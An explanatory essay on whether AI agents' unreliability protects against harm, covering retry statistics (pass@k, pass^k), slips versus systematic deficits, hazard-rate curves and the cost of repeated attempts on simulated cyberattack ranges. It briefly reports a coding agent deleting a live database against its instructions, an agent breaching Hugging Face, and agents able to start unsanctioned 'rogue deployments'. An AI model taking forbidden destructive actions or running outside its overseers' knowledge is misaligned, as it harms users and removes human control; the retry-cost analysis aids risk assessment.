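# Does AI agent unreliability protect against harm? Retries, irreversible actions and human correction

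## The question: can an agent's failures keep people safe?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to reach a goal. People use agents to write code, manage databases and answer customers. The same skills would help someone break into a network or run a fraud, and an agent with access to real accounts can also do damage that nobody wanted. But agents are still unreliable, especially at long tasks. They lose track of what they have done, fail to recover from small errors, and sometimes fail at tasks they completed before. Some people find this reassuring because they think an agent can't do harm if it can't finish the harmful task.

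It is sometimes reasonable to take comfort in an agent's unreliability. Whether it is in a given case depends on how the agent fails and what happens next, and describing these requires a few terms. An attempt is one full run of an agent at a task, from start to success or failure. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the model-testing organisation METR updates as new agents appear. A two-hour horizon there means that the agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

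### The reassuring argument and the reply

The reassuring argument is that an agent cannot yet do serious harm on its own, because serious harm takes many steps, the necessary ones all have to go right, and agents fail at long tasks. Simple arithmetic makes this argument look strong.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated a task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If this rate is constant, an agent with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of getting through each two hours' worth of work. It would then complete a 20-hour task, which is ten such stretches, about once in a thousand attempts. Ord has since concluded that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, which would make success on long tasks more likely than this. Zhao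 (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish whether the rate falls. Either way, success becomes rarer as tasks get longer.

Careful assessors have relied on this reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, attributed the limits of autonomous cyberattacks to agents' inability to carry out long, multi-stage sequences reliably. METR reasoned similarly in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and, extrapolating aggressively, put the worst case for April 2026 at 13 hours 25 minutes. An agent at that level would still fail more often than not at programming jobs that take an expert over 20 hours. "Rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire resources and evade shutdown, would require much more reliability because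 police and fraud investigators would be working against the agent. METR therefore judged it very unlikely in the following six months. The evaluation did not cover misuse.

Events have since weakened the premise that agents cannot finish tasks. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In July an agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's security testing, and Hugging Face described the intrusion as driven "end-to-end" by an autonomous agent system (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). In November Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. The tools succeeded on their own but left noisy traces, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.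 The safety margin is the gap between what an agent can do and what a given harm would require. That margin is gone for some attacks, but it may still be large for more demanding harms, where the argument deserves consideration.

Even where agents still fail, it does not follow that their failures keep people safe. How much a failure rate protects people depends on what happens after a failure. An agent might fail nine in ten attempts at a harmful task. If each failure costs the misuser (a person or group who directs an agent towards harm) a few dollars of computing and nobody notices, the misuser will run the agent again. If the first failure alerts the target, and the target shuts the misuser out for good, the same failure rate does protect people. A failure after which the misuser cannot try again is a terminal failure.

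When an agent fails, a person can also step in, correct the faulty part and let the agent carry on from the last checkpoint, a point where someone or something has checked and saved the work. Only the failed part then needs repeating. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people usually work this way in cyber operations, breaking the work into manageable pieces and intervening when the AI system goes wrong. In one intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, the attackers automated 80 to 90% of the effort and reserved human involvement for the critical decisions. They evidently found the agent worth using even though it could never have finished alone. Sometimes the failure is itself the harm, as when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account.

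### Two agents that both score 50%

Two agents can both average 50% on the same hundred tasks but fail in different ways. An erratic agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, while a steady agent always solves the same fifty and never solves the rest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of testing agents misses this difference, because an accuracy score shows how often an agent fails but not whether it keeps failing the same tasks.

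If each agent gets ten attempts at each task, the erratic agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance (½ to the tenth power) of failing a given task every time, so it solves 99.9% of the tasks at least once. The steady agent still solves 50%.

The erratic agent's failures are random slips, which a fresh attempt at the same task may well avoid. The steady agent has a systematic deficit, a missing ability that makes it fail the same task in practically every attempt. Two measures show the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass-hat-k") is the chance that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to tests of code-writing models and pass^k to τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines them over a set of tasks, as the share that the agent passes at least once in k runs and the share that it passes every time.

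| Attempts per task (k) | Erratic agent: pass@k | Erratic agent: pass^k | Steady agent: pass@k | Steady agent: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

The figures for the erratic agent assume that attempts are independent, so one failure does not make the next more likely, and that a failed attempt does not change the task. Neither assumption holds if a real target notices an attempt and changes its defences.

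Which measure matters depends on what the user needs. A business that uses an agent to handle refunds needs every run to succeed, so the relevant measure is pass^k. For a misuser who can retry freely and needs only one success, it is pass@k. The two scores can differ widely for current agents. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi-K3 scored 93.89% on pass@20 and 17.60% on pass^20. A manager would consider that agent unreliable, but it would complete nearly all the tasks for someone who needed each done only once and could try twenty times.

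The erratic agent is not always the more dangerous one. If a misuser gets a single attempt, the erratic agent has a 50% chance of completing any harmful task in the set. The steady agent always completes half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so whether it is more dangerous than the erratic agent depends on which half the harmful task is in.

A deficit also protects people only under particular conditions: a given model, with given tools and a given budget. A change in any of these can produce a capability jump, which turns near-certain failure at a task into frequent success. The deficit may also be only apparent, because an agent can look incapable when it is just badly set up. This can happen when an evaluator does too little elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions that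 outside parties with better supporting software reportedly got greater cyber capabilities from some models than testing before release had found.

Real agents mix the two types. METR's FAQ covers almost the same question, asking whether a two-hour horizon means that an agent can do half of all two-hour tasks or that it has an even chance on each. METR's answer is "somewhere in between".

### Who or what is behind the harm

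The *International AI Safety Report* treats malicious use, reliability failures and loss of control as separate risks. They need to be kept separate here too, because a failure means something different in each.

The argument that an agent's failures keep people safe fits best when someone is misusing the agent, because a failure then hinders the misuser and, at least temporarily, protects everyone else. But misusers are also the people most determined to overcome failures, and they can run the agent again, repair its work or pick an easier target.

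An agent's failures don't protect an ordinary user, because errors such as an incorrect refund or a broken program are themselves the harm. A person who checks the result before it takes effect can help. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Making agents more dependable reduces the harm to ordinary users, but it also makes the agents more useful for attacks unless something else stops the misuser.

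The remaining case is an agent that acts against its instructions without anyone misusing it. Its failures protect people mainly by exposing what it is doing, which only helps if somebody is watching. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The Hugging Face breach was detected and contained after the agent had reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials.

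The categories overlap in practice. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The deletion was both an error that affected the user and a breach of an explicit rule, so an assessor can file such a case under either heading, as long as they count it only once.

### Writing down the harm pathway

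A failure rate can't answer "Could this agent do serious harm?" because the question is too vague. The assessor should first write down the pathway, meaning the chain of events that leads from the agent to the damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this term instead of "threat modelling" because some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. The five questions below cover what matters for failures, using the example of a criminal group that wants to steal a company's customer records.

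- Who acts? A criminal group of middling skill, directing an agent. It matters how many such groups there are and how often each would try. For an ordinary user's error, the answer would be a firm with no bad intentions.
- Which steps are needed? Getting into the network, finding the records and getting them out. Steps that would merely help the group do not belong on the list, since an agent can fail at those without saving anyone.
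- What counts as success? If any company's records will do, the group has thousands of targets and needs one success. If it wants one company's records, it has one target. Part of the records may be enough.
- What does a failed step cost? Perhaps an hour and some computing. Perhaps the access that the group had already gained.
- Who could step in? The company's security staff, or the provider of the AI model, who can close the group's account. If the group runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, the provider drops out.

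The last question is the easiest to overlook when the evidence comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network where evaluators test attacks safely. A range contains only the defenders evaluators put there, so when an agent succeeds on an undefended range, they haven't measured how likely it is to be interrupted.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quantify such a pathway. They estimate the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each necessary step and the damage a success does, and then combine the estimates. Because the number of attempts is estimated separately, an agent that is no better than last year's at any step can still raise the yearly harm if it lets actors make more attempts. Murray and colleagues also warn against splitting a pathway into too many steps, because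 every explicit step commits the assessor to one route and real attackers may take another.

That warning matters most where safety rests on a missing ability, which protects people only if every route to the harm requires that ability. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that severe harm from a misaligned model would require both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, and that the model lacked this combination. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers drew up their own pathways to harm and looked for one that needed no such stealth. They found precedents that did not involve AI. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into service. Within 45 minutes the code had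 sent more than four million orders to the market, and the losses passed $460 million. Access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause this without any concealment. The precedent does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but it undercuts the claim that harm on this scale requires expert stealth.

Once the pathway is written down, the assessor can find out whether the agent's failures on the necessary steps are random slips or systematic deficits. The assessor can then work out how much retries and repairs by hand would help a misuser, and where one failure would end the attempt. An overall judgement also has to wait until the assessor has considered the harm that slips cause by themselves and how long any systematic deficit is likely to last.

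## Telling random slips from systematic deficits

To tell random slips from systematic deficits, an assessor has to run the agent many times on each task and record a separate success rate for each. An average across tasks can hide the difference, because an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 50%, and so does one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

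The procedure is simple but expensive. For each necessary step on the harm pathway, the assessor chooses several tasks that resemble it. The agent attempts each task repeatedly, always from the same starting state and with the same model, tools and budget, and the assessor counts the successes. Failures on a task that the agent sometimes solves are random slips, while failure on every attempt may reveal a systematic deficit. Bad luck, a broken task or poor elicitation can also make the agent fail every time.

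METR, which normally gives an agent at least six runs at each task, has published such a breakdown for an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks, not the roughly two thirds observed. If the agent succeeded about half the time on the tasks with mixed results, about two thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it never solved.

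This 2025 result covers one agent, GPT-5, which came out in August of that year, working at the edge of its ability. Later agents complete much longer tasks, so assessing them requires newer measurements. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### The split in newer agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 include enough attempts per task to tell random slips from systematic deficits. Thinkingbox, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, has 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each agent attempts each task 20 times. Every attempt begins with a fresh copy of the company's records, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four recent models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks.

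The last column of the table shows how many of an agent's failed attempts were at tasks it never solved. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Agent | Benchmark | Average success | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks always solved | Share of failures on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox | 66.5% | 21% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
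| GPT-5.4 | Thinkingbox | 65.4% | 9% | 66% | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Thinkingbox | 58.3% | 29% | 25% | 46% | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | Thinkingbox | 57.4% | 6% | 80% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Bank-World | 48.8% | 32% | 42% | 26% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Bank-World | 43.0% | 30% | 54% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Bank-World | 37.5% | 24% | 74% | 2% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | Bank-World | 35.3% | 16% | 82% | 2% | 25% |

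GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average on Thinkingbox, but Astra is close to the steady agent and Kimi-K3 is close to the erratic one. Most of Astra's failures were on tasks it never solved. Kimi-K3 solved almost every task at least once but rarely solved the same task all 20 times. Its pass^20 score of 17.6% is a little higher than the 13% of tasks it always solved, because Thinkingbox estimates pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power. A task solved 19 times out of 20 therefore still counts as 0.36 of a task.

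The split does not simply follow the age of the model. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the same company, but it failed every attempt on only 45 tasks, compared with Astra's 147. GPT-5.4 therefore solved at least 102 of the tasks that Astra never solved. Astra probably has the ability to solve at least some of these, but a habitual way of working may be getting in its way, which would be easier to change than a missing ability.

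These proportions do not carry over to harmful tasks, because both benchmarks consist of ordinary office work. The two benchmarks are also not comparable, because an agent has more chances to solve a task in 20 attempts than in eight. In Thinkingbox, another model plays the customer and its wording changes between attempts, so not all of the variation comes from the agent. But the table shows that a success rate near 50% is compatible with almost any mixture of slips and deficits, even among current models.

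### When the same mistake recurs

The assessor should read the failed attempts as well as count the successes, because a systematic deficit tends to produce the same mistake repeatedly.

Rupawalla's banking tasks include several examples. In one, the agent had to divide $40,000 among business partners. Gemini 4 Argon got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven. All fifteen failed attempts produced the same payments, apparently because the agents had left out a $275 debt owed to the business. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the shares correctly every time, so a group using Gemini could have avoided this deficit by switching to either of those models.

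All four models failed another task, on refunds for returned goods, in most attempts. They calculated credits that already allowed for the processing fees, then charged the customer the fees again. Gemini and Sol did this in seven of eight attempts, Grok in all eight and Opus in five. But Opus completed the task correctly twice and Sol once, so although the mistake was systematic in that it recurred, those two models did not lack the ability to do the task. Only one of the 50 tasks scored zero in all 32 attempts. It required the agent to work out how much credit was left for paying suppliers. In the failure that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read how much the customer had already borrowed but left it out of the calculation.

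*DMAIC-Bench* examines one kind of recurring failure in more detail. Its 97 tasks follow the steps of industrial quality control, where a check at one stage determines whether the next analysis is valid. If the measuring instrument is unreliable, for example, the agent should stop or take a different route. The benchmark compares tasks at the same stage but with different data, so that the check passes in one version and fails in the other. Averaged over 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the check passed. When it failed, they mostly carried on anyway, and made the right choice 19% of the time.

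This happened across attempts as well as across models. Each model attempted every task three times. Depending on the model, it succeeded at least once on 23% to 37% of tasks and all three times on 10% to 29%. Eighteen of the tasks required the agent to switch to a different analysis after a failed check. Eleven of the 13 models did not complete any of these 18 tasks in all three attempts, and none completed more than two. Six of the 234 first attempts at these tasks took the correct alternative route.

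At least some of the models can probably act on a failed check, because adding a few sentences to their instructions removed most of the deficit in one model and part of it in another. In a follow-up experiment, the models were told that a justified stop counted as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, although its accuracy on passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on failed checks. DeepSeek-v4-pro did not improve with this instruction, but it reached 44% on a smaller set of tasks when the instructions spelled out the rules for each check.

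The size of the deficit also depends on the scoring. The benchmark counts a failure whenever an agent runs an analysis that the check ruled out, even if the agent then leaves the result out of its report. Human experts reviewed a sample of the failed checks and judged the reports. They accepted about 50% of them, where the automatic scoring accepted 17%. An assessor should use the benchmark's count if running the step would cause the harm, and the experts' count if the harm would come from someone acting on the conclusion.

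### Measuring consistency with one number

With hundreds of tasks, a summary figure is useful. Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that they call outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the agent's observed success rate on task t. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, a task it solves half the time scores 0, and a task it solves four times out of five scores 0.36. In the long run, the erratic agent would therefore score 0 and the steady agent would score 1.

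Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that asks a general assistant to browse the web and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to zero. Any remaining variation had to come from sources such as hardware rounding or the load on the provider's servers.

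Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. The study used one software set-up per benchmark, so other set-ups might give different results.

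The measure gives the same score to an agent that always succeeds at a harmful task and an agent that always fails at it, so safety assessors should always read it alongside the success rates. It also scores agents too high when they make few attempts at each task. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five attempts per task it will score about 0.2 on average, because five attempts can't split evenly between successes and failures. With a single attempt per task, every agent scores a perfect 1. Readers should take the definition from the published paper, since an earlier preprint contained a mistake in the calculation.

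### Bias and variance in the "Hot Mess" study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question from statistics. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. To find out, they split a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The authors use "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes cancel out on average.

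For a single pass-or-fail test, this share equals the probability p that the agent passes. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p. The error is therefore all bias on a test the agent never passes, and almost all variance on one it nearly always passes.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system would behave in situations that matter for safety. The experiments also included small models trained to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

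In all these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about hard questions. But even among answers to the same question, longer ones were more inconsistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias.

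The share is calculated over a whole group of questions, so it can rise even if the agent always fails some of them. The study therefore does not show that failures on long tasks are mostly random slips, or that the agent will eventually succeed if it keeps trying.

Variance can also be high when the agent has no chance of success. If a model answers a four-option question by picking at random among the three wrong options, the squared-error version of the measure gives an error of 2, a squared bias of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3. Variance makes up a third of the error, yet the model never gives the right answer. To learn whether an agent can ever succeed at a task, the assessor still needs to know how often it has succeeded.

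### What a curve of success against task length can show

Much of the public discussion relies on less detailed evidence, namely how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The constant hazard rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* was an attempt to explain this fall. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the model gives the chance of completing a task of length t as

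S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and that an agent's 80% time horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error of the prediction. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that one failed step ruins a long task and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. If that is right, agents fail long tasks mainly because random slips have had more time to occur.

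Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when the shape parameter k equals 1 and falls over time when k is below 1, so in the second case an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but k did not seem to depend on capability.

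This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reassuring argument relies on long tasks being nearly impossible for agents, and whether they are depends on the value of k. With a constant rate, an agent with a two-hour time horizon completes a 20-hour task in about 0.1% of attempts. That rises to about 0.4% with k at 0.9 and about 6% with k at 0.6.

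The data do not determine that value precisely. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with the logistic curve that METR uses and found that each fit better for seven of the 14 models. The curves nearly match around the 50% success mark, where the data are most informative, but diverge for very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the 99% time horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

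A falling curve is also weaker evidence about the agent than it seems. Suppose that, at every task length, half the tasks are easy for an agent and half are nearly hopeless. In each hour of work, the agent has a constant 5% chance of failing on an easy task and a constant 90% chance of failing on a nearly hopeless one.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hopeless tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
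|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 hours | 90.3% | 1% | 45.6% | 13.1% |
| 3 hours | 85.7% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 5.9% |
| 4 hours | 81.5% | 0.01% | 40.7% | 5.1% |

Hopeless tasks account for nearly all the early failures, and only easy tasks remain after that. The combined figures therefore make the agent look much more dependable after the first hour, even though it hasn't improved. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this is called the frailty effect. Frail patients die early, so the death rate in a group can fall even though nobody in it is getting healthier.

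Ord's 2025 essay had already raised this possibility in a footnote. If some tasks are harder than others per minute of work, the combined hazard rate will fall even if the rate within each task is constant. METR's breakdown for GPT-5 suggests that tasks do differ in this way, so we should expect k to be below 1 even for an agent whose hazard rate never falls within a task. The human figure has the same problem, and it also combines people of different ability, which may explain part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6.

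The two explanations lead an assessor to different conclusions. Suppose an agent completes 6% of 20-hour tasks. It might have a 6% chance at each task if its hazard rate falls within each one, or it might complete 6% of the tasks every time and the rest never if the tasks are a mixture. Zhao finds that success curves cannot establish whether the rate falls within a task, so choosing a better curve will not distinguish these cases. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can distinguish them, especially if the assessor also records how far each attempt got before it failed.

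### The dispute over 80% time horizons

The same problem underlies an argument about METR's 80% time horizons, which people often use as a sign of dependable performance. METR's logistic curve gives every task of a given length the same chance of success. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a discussion forum, instead gave each task its own difficulty and found that difficulty varied widely among tasks of equal length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as a typical task nearly five times as long.

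An 80% horizon can then mean two things. The post's "typical" horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. Its "marginal" horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds in 80% of attempts on tasks picked at random. The marginal horizon is much shorter, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than very easy ones can raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published about 15 minutes. The post argued that METR was reporting something like the typical horizon and therefore overstated what agents could do by a factor of about ten.

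A commenter from METR's side replied that METR does not calculate the average difficulty of tasks at a given length. It fits the curve to all attempts at all tasks, including hard ones, which brings the result closer to the marginal horizon. For the newest model in the comparison, the post put the typical horizon at about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon at about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The post's author agreed that METR's method did not give the typical horizon, but doubted that it gave the marginal one either.

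A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post had mistaken errors in the human times for differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. Errors in these estimates make tasks of supposedly equal length look more varied than they are.

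METR's March 2026 review of its own methods supports this. Fitting reasonable alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore looks too strong, although it would not be surprising if METR's figures were off by a factor of two. Even with a perfect 80% horizon, an assessor could not tell whether failures were random or systematic, since the agent could fail one attempt in five at every task or fail every attempt at one task in five.

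### How this step goes wrong

The most common mistake is to run each task only once. A single attempt can't show whether a failure was a random slip or a systematic deficit, and even a handful of attempts can mislead. An agent that solves a task one time in five has about a one in four chance of failing six times in a row. Extra attempts help only if they are independent. If one attempt leaves files or altered records behind, the agent faces a different task on the next attempt.

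Averages over different kinds of work can also mislead. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32%, but it scored 69% on retail tasks and 8% on car insurance. Time horizons vary even more between fields. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. If a harm pathway depends on one of these skills, the assessor needs the figure for that skill.

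Broken tasks are especially easy to mistake for systematic deficits, because even a perfect agent fails every time if the answer key is wrong. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Before calling a task impossible for an agent, the assessor should confirm that a correct solution passes and that the agent had enough time and computing power to reach one.

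Technical faults can have the opposite effect and make a steady agent look erratic. Thinkingbox counts a crashed connection or a system error as a failed attempt, so an agent that can always do a task may appear to fail it now and then. Of the failed Thinkingbox attempts examined, 67% had changed some record, finished normally and ended without an error message from the last tool. An assessor who relied on those signs without checking the outcome would have counted these attempts as successes.

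Finally, people infer causes from the shape of a curve, which may have little to do with the tasks of interest. In METR's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the agent succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results on short tasks were better and its results on long tasks were the same. Without the short-task failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line earlier.

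The records of the attempts are a better guide to causes. In *DMAIC-Bench*, the 13 models made 548 wrong decisions after failed checks on their first attempts. In 201 cases the agent had reported the correct result of the check but took the wrong route anyway. In 111 it had calculated the result wrongly, and in 82 it had not calculated it at all. The remaining cases were mostly unreported results or results that pointed to the other route. All 548 count the same in a success rate, but clearer instructions about when to stop might be enough for an agent that had the right result, while an agent that could not do the calculation would need a better tool or model.

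## Working out what retries buy a misuser

A misuser's gain from rerunning an agent depends on the agent's success rate on the particular task, the cost of each attempt, and whether the misuser can tell success from failure.

The basic formula is short. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

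pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Let N be the average number of attempts a misuser needs to succeed. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − p, which puts the misuser back at the start, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), credits the testing firm Irregular with proposing this measure for cyber evaluations. In practice, evaluators divide the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes.

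### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones provides real success rates for these formulas. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts inside the network, which nobody defends.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and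 it finished once in 10 attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026).

| Success rate per attempt | Model with this result | Within 3 attempts | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Kimi K3 | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | Mythos Preview (April), GPT-5.5 | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | Mythos Preview (May) | 94% | 99% | 99.99% |

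An agent that fails seven attempts in ten would therefore almost certainly finish The Last Ones within ten tries. Retries matter much less when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is close to 0 or 1. On Zero Energy, a harder range, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

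Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be as low as 29% or above 99%. The improvement from 3 to 6 successes could also be partly luck, since two models with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

Ten failures in a row don't show that p is zero either. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, an assessor needs about 300 attempts without a success. A misuser whose agent succeeds 1% of the time also needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success. So if an assessor makes far fewer attempts than a misuser could, the assessor may miss a success rate that the misuser could exploit.

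### What an attempt costs

The cost of an attempt depends mainly on the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which its provider charges for. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. An early and widely repeated estimate put the cost of an attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) explains that this figure is a ceiling because it applies the output rate of $125 per million tokens to every token, although text that the model only reads costs $25 per million.

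AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later reported that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Crosley estimated that an attempt with Mythos Preview cost a few hundred dollars, based on its list price of five times that of Opus.

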